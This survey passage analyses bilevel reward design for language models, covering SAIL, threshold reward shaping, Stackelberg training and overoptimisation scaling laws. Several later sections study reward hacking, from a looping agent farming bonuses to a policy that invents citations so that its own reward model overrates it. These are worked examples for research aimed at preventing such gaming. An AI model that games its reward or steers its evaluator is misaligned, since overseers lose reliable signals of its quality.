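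Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for self-interested participants, handles unknown rewards by giving participants an incentive to report them truthfully. Thoma and colleagues describe a setting in which bidders report their rewards, and the designer trains a policy on a weighted sum of the reports and charges each bidder a payment. The designer searches only among payment rules under which bidders do best by reporting truthfully. The designer must be able to choose the policy and collect payments, which is rarely possible with an independent agent that trains itself.

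## Applying the approach to language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually control its reward, reference policy and training, so they have all the access that the earlier methods require. However, the size of the model makes those methods difficult to apply.

### What an exact hypergradient costs

Implicit differentiation uses the inverse of the Hessian of the policy's objective. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which would fill about 256 million terabytes in single precision. Inverting it would take about $5\times10^{29}$ operations, or 16,000 years on a machine that does $10^{18}$ operations per second. Many developers train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, but the Hessian for an adapter with 20 million parameters would still fill 1,600 terabytes.

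Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, call the calculation infeasible for language models, and Gauthier and colleagues use a first-order approximation for the same reason. They are right that building the full matrix is infeasible, but the Neumann series avoids that step. Twenty terms of the series take less compute than a hundred gradient steps, though the result may be noisy.

Retraining the policy takes much more computation. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters in runs of 1,000 gradient steps with a batch size of 32. A designer who made 1,000 reward updates and repeated that training after each one would need a million gradient steps and 32 million training examples. Starting each run from the previous policy reduces the number of steps needed, but even 50 steps per update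 would total 50,000, as many as in fifty ordinary runs.

Language models do have one feature that makes the problem easier. If we treat a whole response as a single action, the best response to a reward has the closed form given in the background section. For one prompt, let $u(y)$ be the designer's true reward for response $y$ and $r_\phi(y)$ the reward used in training. The hypergradient of the average true reward is then

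$$\frac{dF}{d\phi}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(u(y),\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big)$$

This is the softmax derivative from the trajectory-based methods, applied to a single decision, with the KL weight $\beta$ as the temperature. It contains no Hessian, but estimating it requires samples from the retrained policy. Ding and colleagues avoid the retraining by optimising the policy directly. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the model's response from samples of the base model.

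### SAIL: one level instead of two

SAIL starts from PARL's preference objective. The best response to a reward $r$ is $\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when we subtract one reward from another:

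$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Preferences depend only on this difference, so the designer can search over policies instead of rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, uses the same substitution to train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons. Ding and colleagues apply it to comparisons that change with the policy. Write $d_\theta(y_w,y_l)$ for the right-hand side above, where $y_w$ is the response that the judge prefers and $y_l$ the other one. The problem becomes

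$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\sigma\big(d_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big)\big]$$

There is no inner problem left to solve, because every policy is already the best response to the reward that it defines. The influence term survives as an ordinary policy gradient:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\sigma(d_\theta)\big]}_{\text{DPO gradient}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\log\sigma(d_\theta)\big]}_{\text{influence}}$$

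(The printed version has $y_w$ in both places.) As in PARL, the influence term favours pairs whose labels are easy to predict. Ding and colleagues argue that this leads to diverse responses and efficient exploration.

The reduction makes PARL's objective practical to optimise without changing its solution, so SAIL has the same bias as PARL. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the earlier case with two behaviours gives the same loss, so the gap that minimises SAIL's loss is again 1.08. DPO on a fixed set of A–B comparisons finds the correct gap of 2. SAIL's policy is more diverse only because it chooses the worse behaviour more often.

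Better optimisation would not remove this bias. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) gives what it describes as the first convergence guarantees for SAIL's one-level objective. Under certain conditions, and with an added reverse-KL regulariser, projected gradient ascent converges to the global optimum at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In the two-behaviour case, a regulariser that pulls the policy towards a uniform reference reduces the gap further below 1.08.

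*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with unreliable labels by minimising SAIL's loss under the worst labelling rule within a set distance of the assumed one. Suppose judges appear to prefer A to B 88% of the time, but the true figure could be 5 percentage points higher or lower. For a fixed pair, the worst case is 83%, so the best gap falls from 2 to about 1.59. This protects against wrong labels but loses some accuracy if the labels are right.

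### Letting the model label its own responses

New pairs of responses need preference labels, and Ding and colleagues obtain these partly from the policy itself. Since the policy defines a reward, it also defines a probability that one response is better than another. They mix this probability, with weight $\lambda$, into the preferences estimated from the original data, and add a gradient term to account for the policy's effect on its own labels.

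That extra term increases the policy's confidence. If the policy supplied all the labels, it could maximise its likelihood by becoming certain about every pair, whether or not it was right. When $\lambda=0.3$ and the original data favour one response in a pair 88% of the time, the best-fitting probability for that response rises to 94%.

The experiments compared three variants with DPO. Each variant mixes new responses or labels into the original data, and the table shows where they come from. The experiments trained Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a larger general dataset. GPT-4 then judged each model's responses against the preferred responses in the dataset.

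| Method | New responses from | New labels from | Qwen: win rate relative to DPO | Qwen: extra training time | Phi-3: win rate | Llama-3: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | None | – | – | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| SAIL-DDP | None | Policy | +3.9% | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| SAIL-DPP | Policy | Policy | +11.6% | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| SAIL-DPR | Policy | Reward model | +11.4% | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

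Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants beat DPO on win rate, but SAIL-DDP did worse than DPO on Llama-3. It increased the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses from 3.32 to 4.30. This fits the calculation above, since the model became more confident without giving better answers.

The variants with new responses did clearly better, but the comparison with DPO doesn't show why, because they also used the influence term. New responses alone might account for most of the gain. Ding and colleagues left iterative DPO, which also trains on new responses, out of their main baselines because of the resources it needs. The gains were much smaller on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 Turbo scored out of 10. SAIL-DPP raised the average from 8.44 to 8.55 on Phi-3 and from 8.05 to 8.33 on Llama-3, while SAIL-DPR slightly lowered it on Phi-3.

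### Why the best training reward can differ from the true one

SAIL is a method for finding a reward that predicts preferences. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the designer already has the user's true reward $u$ and ask which reward $r$ to give the model. Their answer differs from standard practice, which is to train on $u$ itself.

In one example, the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. With $\beta=1$, a model trained with those values as rewards gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the base model. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises that to 69%.

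The designer gains from exaggerating because the two levels have different objectives. The model maximises reward minus a KL penalty, while the designer in this problem cares only about the average true reward. If the designer's objective included the same KL penalty, training on $u$ would be optimal.

Without some limit, the designer would exaggerate forever, as with the free bonus in the earlier two-action example. Wang and colleagues therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and a cap $B$. Their theorem states that the best reward for each prompt is a threshold function of the true one:

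$$r^*(y)=\begin{cases}B & \text{if } u(y)>m^*\\ 0 & \text{if } u(y)<m^*\end{cases}\qquad\text{where}\quad m^*=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{r^*}}[u(y)]$$

The threshold $m^*$ equals the model's average true reward after training on $r^*$. A response whose true reward is exactly $m^*$ can be assigned any reward in the range.

The proof, for a finite set of responses, differentiates the designer's objective with respect to the reward of one response:

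$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]}{\partial r(y)}=\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta}\big(u(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\big)$$

The derivative is positive for every response better than the current average and negative for every worse one. At the optimum, the designer therefore sets the reward to the cap for the better responses and to zero for the worse ones.

To find the threshold, the designer samples responses from the base model and solves

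$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,(u(y)-m)\big]=0$$

where $w(y)$ is $e^{B/\beta}$ for responses at or above $m$ and 1 for those below. The left side falls steadily as $m$ rises, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the single solution.

### One prompt with three answers

Suppose a prompt has a poor, an adequate and an excellent answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The base model gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Let $\beta=1$ and $B=2$.

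If only the excellent answer gets the full reward, the model's average true reward is 0.75. The adequate answer is worth 1, which is more than this average, so it should get the full reward too. The average then rises to 0.89, which lies between the values of the poor and adequate answers, so the theorem's condition holds with 0.89 as the threshold.

| Rewards used in training | Poor | Adequate | Excellent | Average true reward | KL from base |
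|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0 |
| True: 0, 1, 2 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Best answer only: 0, 0, 2 | 53% | 19% | 28% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Threshold: 0, 2, 2 | 24% | 63% | 13% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| True, scaled up: 0, 1.29, 2.58 | 31% | 40% | 29% | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Training with the threshold reward gives a higher average than training with the true reward, but it makes excellent answers less common. The threshold reward gives adequate and excellent answers the same score, and the higher average comes from replacing poor answers with adequate ones. A designer who cares most about the best answers might reasonably prefer the true reward.

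The last row shows a more serious problem with the threshold reward. It also moves the model further from the base model, and multiplying the true reward by 1.29 gives a higher average of $u$ for the same KL divergence. In general, no policy can have a higher average of $u$ than one trained on a multiple of $u$ with the same divergence, because that training maximises the multiple minus the KL penalty. The threshold is therefore the best choice only if the designer limits the size of the reward. A designer who limits divergence from the base model should keep the shape of the true reward and adjust $\beta$, for each prompt if necessary.

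Wang and colleagues use the cap because it limits the divergence. However, their bound for token-by-token generation is the number of tokens times $B/\beta$. For a 128-token response with $\beta=2$ and $B=15$, the largest cap in their experiments, the bound is 960, which is too loose to be useful. A better argument for the cap is that it reduces the harm from large errors in the scores.

### When the true reward is an estimate

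In practice, $u$ is the output of a reward model. Suppose the third answer in the example is worthless but contains something that makes the reward model score it 10. A model trained on the uncapped scores gives that answer 99.9% of the time, compared with 28% for a model trained on the threshold reward with a cap of 2.

Small errors near the threshold have the opposite effect. If the scores are again 0, 1 and 2 but the adequate answer is really worth 0.5, the threshold reward yields an average true value of 0.57 and the unshaped scores yield 0.62. The threshold reward loses its advantage once the adequate answer is worth less than about 0.69, because it puts so much weight on that answer. Wang and colleagues soften the threshold for a similar reason, using

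$$r(y)=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(u(y)-m^*)\big)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives a sharper step.

To test the effect of errors, they first added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. This hardly changed the results, but random noise tends to average out, whereas a reward model's errors can all favour the same kind of bad answer. In a more informative test, they guided the language model with one reward model and scored its answers with another. Shaping still did better than no shaping in all three pairings, but by only 0.06 points in the pairing where the two reward models disagreed most. Those two models ranked 40% of response pairs in opposite orders and agreed on the best of ten responses for only 20% of prompts.

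### Tests of the threshold reward

Wang and colleagues used the shaped reward to steer the choice of words during generation, rather than to train the language model. Steering lets a developer adapt one model to different users. One method, ARGS, scores ten candidates for each next token with the reward model and adds each score to the token's log-probability. The other, controlled decoding, first trains a small network to predict the eventual score, which makes generation faster.

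The table gives the average reward over 1,000 prompts, or 600 for Gemma. HH-RLHF contains conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP contains questions from Reddit. The last baseline rescales each prompt's scores using their minimum and maximum. Rewards can be compared only within a row.

| Model, prompts and method | Base model | Unshaped reward | Rescaled reward | Soft threshold |
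|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 |
| Gemma-2-27B, ARGS | −7.74 | −6.80 | −6.48 | −6.31 |

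The soft threshold had the highest reward in every row, usually by a small margin. Wang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for the unshaped reward first and then used the same value for every method, so the unshaped reward's lower scores were not simply due to a poorly chosen $\beta$. But they report diversity and coherence rather than KL divergence, so the results don't show whether the soft threshold would still have the highest reward at equal divergence.

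GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as better than or equal to the unshaped ones in 67% of comparisons on average. Because this figure includes ties, it is weaker evidence for shaping than it may seem. If 30% of comparisons were ties and each method won half of the rest, the figure would be 65%.

The implementation also departs from the theorem. Wang and colleagues cap the weight $e^{B/\beta}$ at 2 for numerical stability, although it would often be much larger. In the example with three answers, this lowers the threshold from 0.89 to 0.54. They also found that when the cap was high, making the step too sharp lowered the reward. The experiments therefore support a smooth, capped reward centred somewhat above the base model's average, rather than the exact reward in the theorem. On SHP, placing the centre exactly at the average lowered the reward from 3.40 to 3.30 with ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18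 with controlled decoding.

### Replacing the reward with a second policy

All the methods so far give each response a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

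Pásztor and colleagues instead use a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. One policy, the leader, gives an answer $y$. Another, the follower, sees that answer and tries to give a better one, $y'$. Leaving out the KL penalties, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\,\min_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\omega(\cdot|y)}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the leader's policy and $\omega$ the follower's. The leader here is not a designer, since it chooses an answer rather than a reward. In the cycle, the follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A. A user who keeps asking for another answer will therefore see all three within three attempts. With independent draws from a uniform policy, the user has only a 70% chance of seeing their favourite in that time.

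This two-level problem can be solved without the hypergradient, because the follower minimises exactly what the leader maximises. At the follower's best response, a small change in its behaviour therefore has no first-order effect on the leader's objective, and the influence term is zero. This doesn't usually hold in reward design, because the designer and the agent are not direct opponents. Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both policies at once with ordinary gradients and gives the follower a larger step size so that it stays close to its best response. A single language model plays both roles, and the prompt indicates when it should improve a previous answer.

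They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B using HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 dialogues with human ratings. They compared the results using the fitted preference model rather than human judges. By this measure, the leader's answers beat those of a standard RLHF method 61% of the time and were level with those of a method that seeks a Nash equilibrium, in which two policies choose at the same time. The follower's answers beat the standard method's 66% of the time, the Nash method's 59% and the leader's 60%.

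The follower's advantage of having a second attempt doesn't fully explain its gain. When the Nash-trained model revised its own answers, the judge preferred the new version only 49% of the time. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with, and the judge preferred its versions to the standard method's answers 67% of the time.

A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 70-billion-parameter model for feedback. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

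| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO from the same starting model | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

Pásztor and colleagues emphasise the length-controlled result, where the follower scores well above DPO. DPO scores higher on the other two measures, though it also learned from the answers and feedback of stronger models. The follower's weakness on IFEval may come from its longer prompt, since the starting model's accuracy also fell, to 59.9%, when it had to improve an earlier answer.

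### The cost of using these methods

The largest language model that any of these three groups trained or steered has 27 billion parameters. They tested their methods on public datasets and used other models instead of human judges, so the results do not show how the methods perform in a commercial product.

The methods also differ in when they need extra computation. SAIL-DPR takes almost three times as long to train as DPO but adds no computation when the model answers a question. The follower requires a second response each time. For ARGS, calculating the threshold adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response, but scoring ten candidates for every token takes 1,280 reward-model evaluations with or without shaping. Controlled decoding avoids most of those evaluations, but on Llama-3-8B it gave no meaningful improvement over the base model even with the unshaped reward. Wang and colleagues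 suggest using the shaped reward during training instead, which would remove the extra computation at generation time, but they leave testing this to future work.

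## Checking whether the agent games the shaped reward

Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal worth 1 and learns too slowly. The designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the goal and, as with the bicycle in the background section, charges nothing for stepping back. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that steps forward and back forever earns

$$0.1\,(1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.99^2}\approx 5.0$$

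Walking straight to the goal earns only 1.87, of which 0.91 comes from the goal and 0.96 from the bonuses. An agent that keeps looping is gaming the reward, because it scores highly in training and never does what the designer wanted. A bilevel method can remove the loop or make it worse, depending on how the designer scores the trained agent.

### The outer objective decides

For simplicity, suppose the agent chooses once, at the start, between the direct route and the loop, with a temperature of 1. If the bonus is $b$, the direct route is worth $0.91-40.7\,b$ more than the loop, so the agent takes it with probability $p(b)=\sigma(0.91-40.7\,b)$. At a bonus of 0.1, this probability is 4% and falls at a rate of 1.6 per unit of bonus.

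A designer who can measure the real goal gives the direct route a score of 1 and the loop a score of 0. The hypergradient is then −1.6, so the designer lowers the bonus. With no bonus, the agent takes the direct route 71% of the time.

Now suppose the designer scores the agent with a reward model fitted to judgements of short video clips. An agent stepping towards the goal looks promising in a clip, and the model scores the loop 2 and the direct route 1. The designer's objective becomes $p+2(1-p)=2-p$ and the hypergradient is +1.6, so the designer raises the bonus. The method has predicted the agent's response correctly in both cases. With a smaller error, such as a score of 0.5 for the loop, the hypergradient would have been −0.8 and the designer would still have lowered the bonus.

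Bilevel design therefore moves the point of attack from the training reward to the outer objective. BiPaRS could reverse a harmful shaping term because its outer objective was the true reward. For a language model, the covariance formula from the last section gives the size of the problem. If the designer replaces the true reward $u$ with an estimate $u+e$, the hypergradient changes by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(e(y),\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big)$$

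If the estimate overrates long responses, for example, the designer will encourage length.

Chakraborty and colleagues say that the bilevel derivation of *REBEL* prevents reward hacking, and they illustrate the danger with a robot vacuum cleaner that gets a reward when its camera shows no dirt. The robot can earn this reward by driving up to a wall. But the outer objective in *REBEL* is the likelihood of the preference labels. If the judges watch the same camera images, they will prefer the run that ends at the wall, and a reward that pays for it will predict their labels well. (Preference likelihood also favours behaviour that is easy to label, as described earlier.)

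### Overoptimisation in standard reward modelling

A designer who uses a fitted reward model as the outer objective should expect the same gaming as in standard reward modelling, where researchers have measured it. Measuring it with human judges takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in their place. They fitted proxy reward models to its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

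$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The gain peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$ and is back to zero where $\log d=a/b$. Whatever the coefficients, a policy that reaches $e^2\approx7.4$ times the KL divergence at the peak has lost everything it gained. If $a/b=3$, for example, the peak is at a divergence of 55 and the gain is gone at 403.

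Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same curve to GPT-4's judgements of models trained with methods such as DPO. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Correcting the training objective for response length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

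More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Both limits come from the same fact, that the best of $n$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A policy with a divergence of $K$ can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. And $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so a policy that learned only from them knows nothing about the rest. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of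 divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of responses increased. With error-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. A line in $\log M$ fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a divergence of about 8, far less than many trained policies reach. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

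The bound applies to any method that learns from $M$ comparisons, including a bilevel one, if the designer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. PARL and ordinary retraining don't meet this condition, because they collect comparisons of the improved policy's behaviour.

Wolf and colleagues found that four rounds of retraining reduced overoptimisation but did not end it. They also compared starting points for the policy in each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. Policies that carried on from the previous round could not recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better than carrying on, but the worst runs still did not recover.

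Wolf and colleagues also found that averages can hide a mismatch between proxy and gold scores. The averages moved closer together from round to round, but in every round the two score distributions drifted apart again at high divergence, where the policy produces the responses that its reward model scores highest.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues describe how a policy can keep gaming the reward model despite retraining. In their reversed problem, where the policy moves first, the policy drifts towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the policy has moved to other outputs that are rare in the reward model's training data. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse and attribute it to the missing steering term.

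We can turn that term into a reward. Let $\ell(y;\phi)$ be the reward model's loss on an output $y$, so that its total loss $L(\theta,\phi)$ is the average of $\ell$ over the policy's outputs plus a regulariser. Implicit differentiation, applied this time to the reward model's training, gives the response of the fitted parameters:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[I(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^{\top}\big],\qquad I(y)=-H_\phi^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\ell(y;\phi^*)$$

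Here $H_\phi$ is the Hessian of the reward model's loss. The influence function $I(y)$ gives the direction and rate at which the fitted parameters change when $y$ gets slightly more weight in the data.

The policy's objective depends on $\phi$ only through its average score, so its derivative is the average score gradient, $\bar g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)]$. Multiplying the two derivatives gives

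$$\text{steering}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,\bar g^{\top}I(y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^{\top}\big]$$

This has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, with $\bar g^{\top}I(y)$ in the place of the reward. A policy that follows its full gradient therefore behaves as if it were training on the effective reward

$$\tilde r(y)=r_{\phi^*}(y)+\bar g^{\top}I(y)$$

The extra term is positive for outputs that, once they are in the training data, raise the policy's average score.

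### Does a foresighted policy correct itself?

Gauthier and colleagues say that a policy that takes the steering term into account is "naturally self-correcting", because it discounts outputs that the reward model overrates. They also note that the same term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overrating them. Both can happen, and squared-error training makes it easy to see when. If judges give each output a score $U(y)$ and the reward model minimises $\tfrac12(r_\phi(y)-U(y))^2$, the effective reward is

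$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-k(y)\,\big[r(y)-U(y)\big],\qquad k(y)=\bar g^{\top}H_\phi^{-1}\nabla_\phi r(y)$$

The bracket is the amount by which the reward model overrates $y$. The factor $k(y)$ is the rate at which the policy's average score rises when judges score $y$ higher. If $k(y)$ is positive, producing an overrated output lowers the policy's average score, because the correction spreads to its other outputs. If $k(y)$ is negative, the correction raises the average score.

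If the reward model can match the judges on every output, the bracket is zero and steering makes no difference. A weaker condition is enough for exact self-correction: the reward model includes an adjustable, unregularised constant and trains to convergence on the current policy's outputs alone. Least-squares fitting then makes the average score equal the average label, so the policy can raise its score after retraining only by raising the judges' average score. In that case, $k(y)$ is 1 for every output and the effective reward is exactly $U(y)$. This holds even for a very crude reward model, but it doesn't protect against errors by the judges.

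Without the constant, a foresighted policy can be worse than an ordinary one. In an example not taken from Gauthier and colleagues, a reward model scores an answer by multiplying a fitted weight $w$ by a single feature, which is +1 if the answer cites its sources carefully and −1 if it invents them. Judges score careful answers 1 and invented sources −5. If every answer is careful, the fitted weight is 1. The model then scores careful answers 1 and invented sources −1, so an ordinary policy rightly stays with careful answers.

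If the policy invents sources in a share $q$ of its answers, the fitted weight rises to $1+4q$, because the bad answers teach the reward model that citations matter more than it thought. The policy's average score is

$$(1+4q)(1-2q)=1+2q-8q^2$$

which is highest at $q=1/8$. There the average score has risen from 1 to 1.125, while the judges' average has fallen from 1 to 0.25. The formula gives the same answer. When all answers are careful, the reward model overrates an invented source by 4 and $k=-1$, so its effective reward is $-1+4=3$, against 1 for a careful answer. Adding a constant to this reward model would remove the incentive, since it could then fit both scores exactly.

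The constant cancels in comparisons, so it can't help. Suppose judges compare each answer with a reference answer that cites nothing and has a feature value of 0. On the Bradley-Terry scale, careful answers are 0.2 better than the reference and answers with invented sources are 5 worse. With no KL penalty, a foresighted policy does best by inventing sources in about 20% of its answers. Its fitted advantage over the reference rises from 0.20 to 0.34, while its true advantage falls from 0.20 to −0.84. A KL penalty towards a model that rarely invents sources would reduce the share of answers with invented sources.

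The claim of self-correction therefore needs conditions that pairwise training doesn't guarantee. Gauthier and colleagues prove that ordinary training can end at a suboptimal action. With a linear reward model and a policy that always moves to its best response, the policy's action can only grow or shrink along the direction of the reward model's initial weights, and it overshoots the best point on that line. This result covers only the ordinary policy, so it doesn't establish that a foresighted one would do well.

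### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds $\gamma$ times the steering term to the reward that the policy trains on. The exact term needs the inverse of $H_\phi$, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it in three ways. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, replace the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the output itself, and use the reward model's current parameters instead of the fully retrained ones. With squared error this leaves

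$$-\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big\|^2$$

The simplified term replaces $k(y)$ with a squared length, which can't be negative, so it always penalises overrated outputs and favours underrated ones. In the example with invented sources, the simplified term is −4 and the exact term is +4. FPO as implemented is therefore safer than the theory behind it, because it penalises the reward model's errors whether or not a foresighted policy would gain from them.

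Gauthier and colleagues checked the approximation along one training run of a small neural reward model. The smallest eigenvalue of $H_\phi$ was negative at all 81 checkpoints, so the assumption of a single best reward model failed throughout. Even so, the corrections with and without the inverse Hessian pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports dropping the Hessian but doesn't test the replacement of $\bar g$, the step that fixes the sign.

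The simplified term contains the true score $U(y)$, which a designer usually doesn't have. The lookahead version estimates this term from updates to the reward model. One gradient step on $y$ changes its score by roughly the learning rate times the simplified term, so Gauthier and colleagues use the change in score between two successive reward models, $r_{\phi_t}(y)-r_{\phi_{t-1}}(y)$. An output whose score has just fallen was probably overrated. For comparisons, they estimate the reward model's overconfidence from the change in the score difference between the two responses.

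### Tests of FPO

In the simplest test, the policy chose a point in 50 dimensions. True utility had a sharp peak of height 10 at a point that used only three of them. The reward model was linear, so it could not represent the peak. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy moved further into the 47 irrelevant dimensions and its true utility fell. With FPO, the policy ended close to the peak.

That success is less surprising than it looks, because the correction gave the policy direct access to the true utility. At the peak, the squared gradient is 12 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, so apart from a cost on large actions the policy was maximising

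$$r-1.2\,(r-U)=1.2\,U-0.2\,r$$

which is mostly the true utility itself. The policy also produced a single output at a time, which even a linear reward model can fit, so exact foresight would have worked here too.

A second test used ten dimensions, 4,000 rounds and a neural reward model with two layers of 32 units. The ordinary policy approached the optimum and then drifted away, while FPO, again with access to the true utility, converged to it. Widening the layers to 256 units largely prevented the drift, as did training the reward model on all past data. Enlarging the store of recent data from 1 output to 500 did not help consistently. The benefit of using all past data agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling all comparisons worked best. A larger reward model and a complete history are simpler than a steering correction, so they are worth trying first.

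For the language-model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained an adapter on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt, the method picked one, and the policy was trained to make that response more likely. Ordinary training picked the response with the highest reward-model score, while FPO added its correction to that score before choosing. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the preference labels. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

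| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true labels against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true labels against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The larger gain came from the version that uses the true labels to correct the selection. Lookahead FPO is the version a designer could use in practice, but the evidence for it is weak. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), and all the training runs used the same random seed. Its estimate of the reward model's error worked well, with the correct sign for 93% of candidate responses. The correction changed which response the method picked in 45% of rounds.

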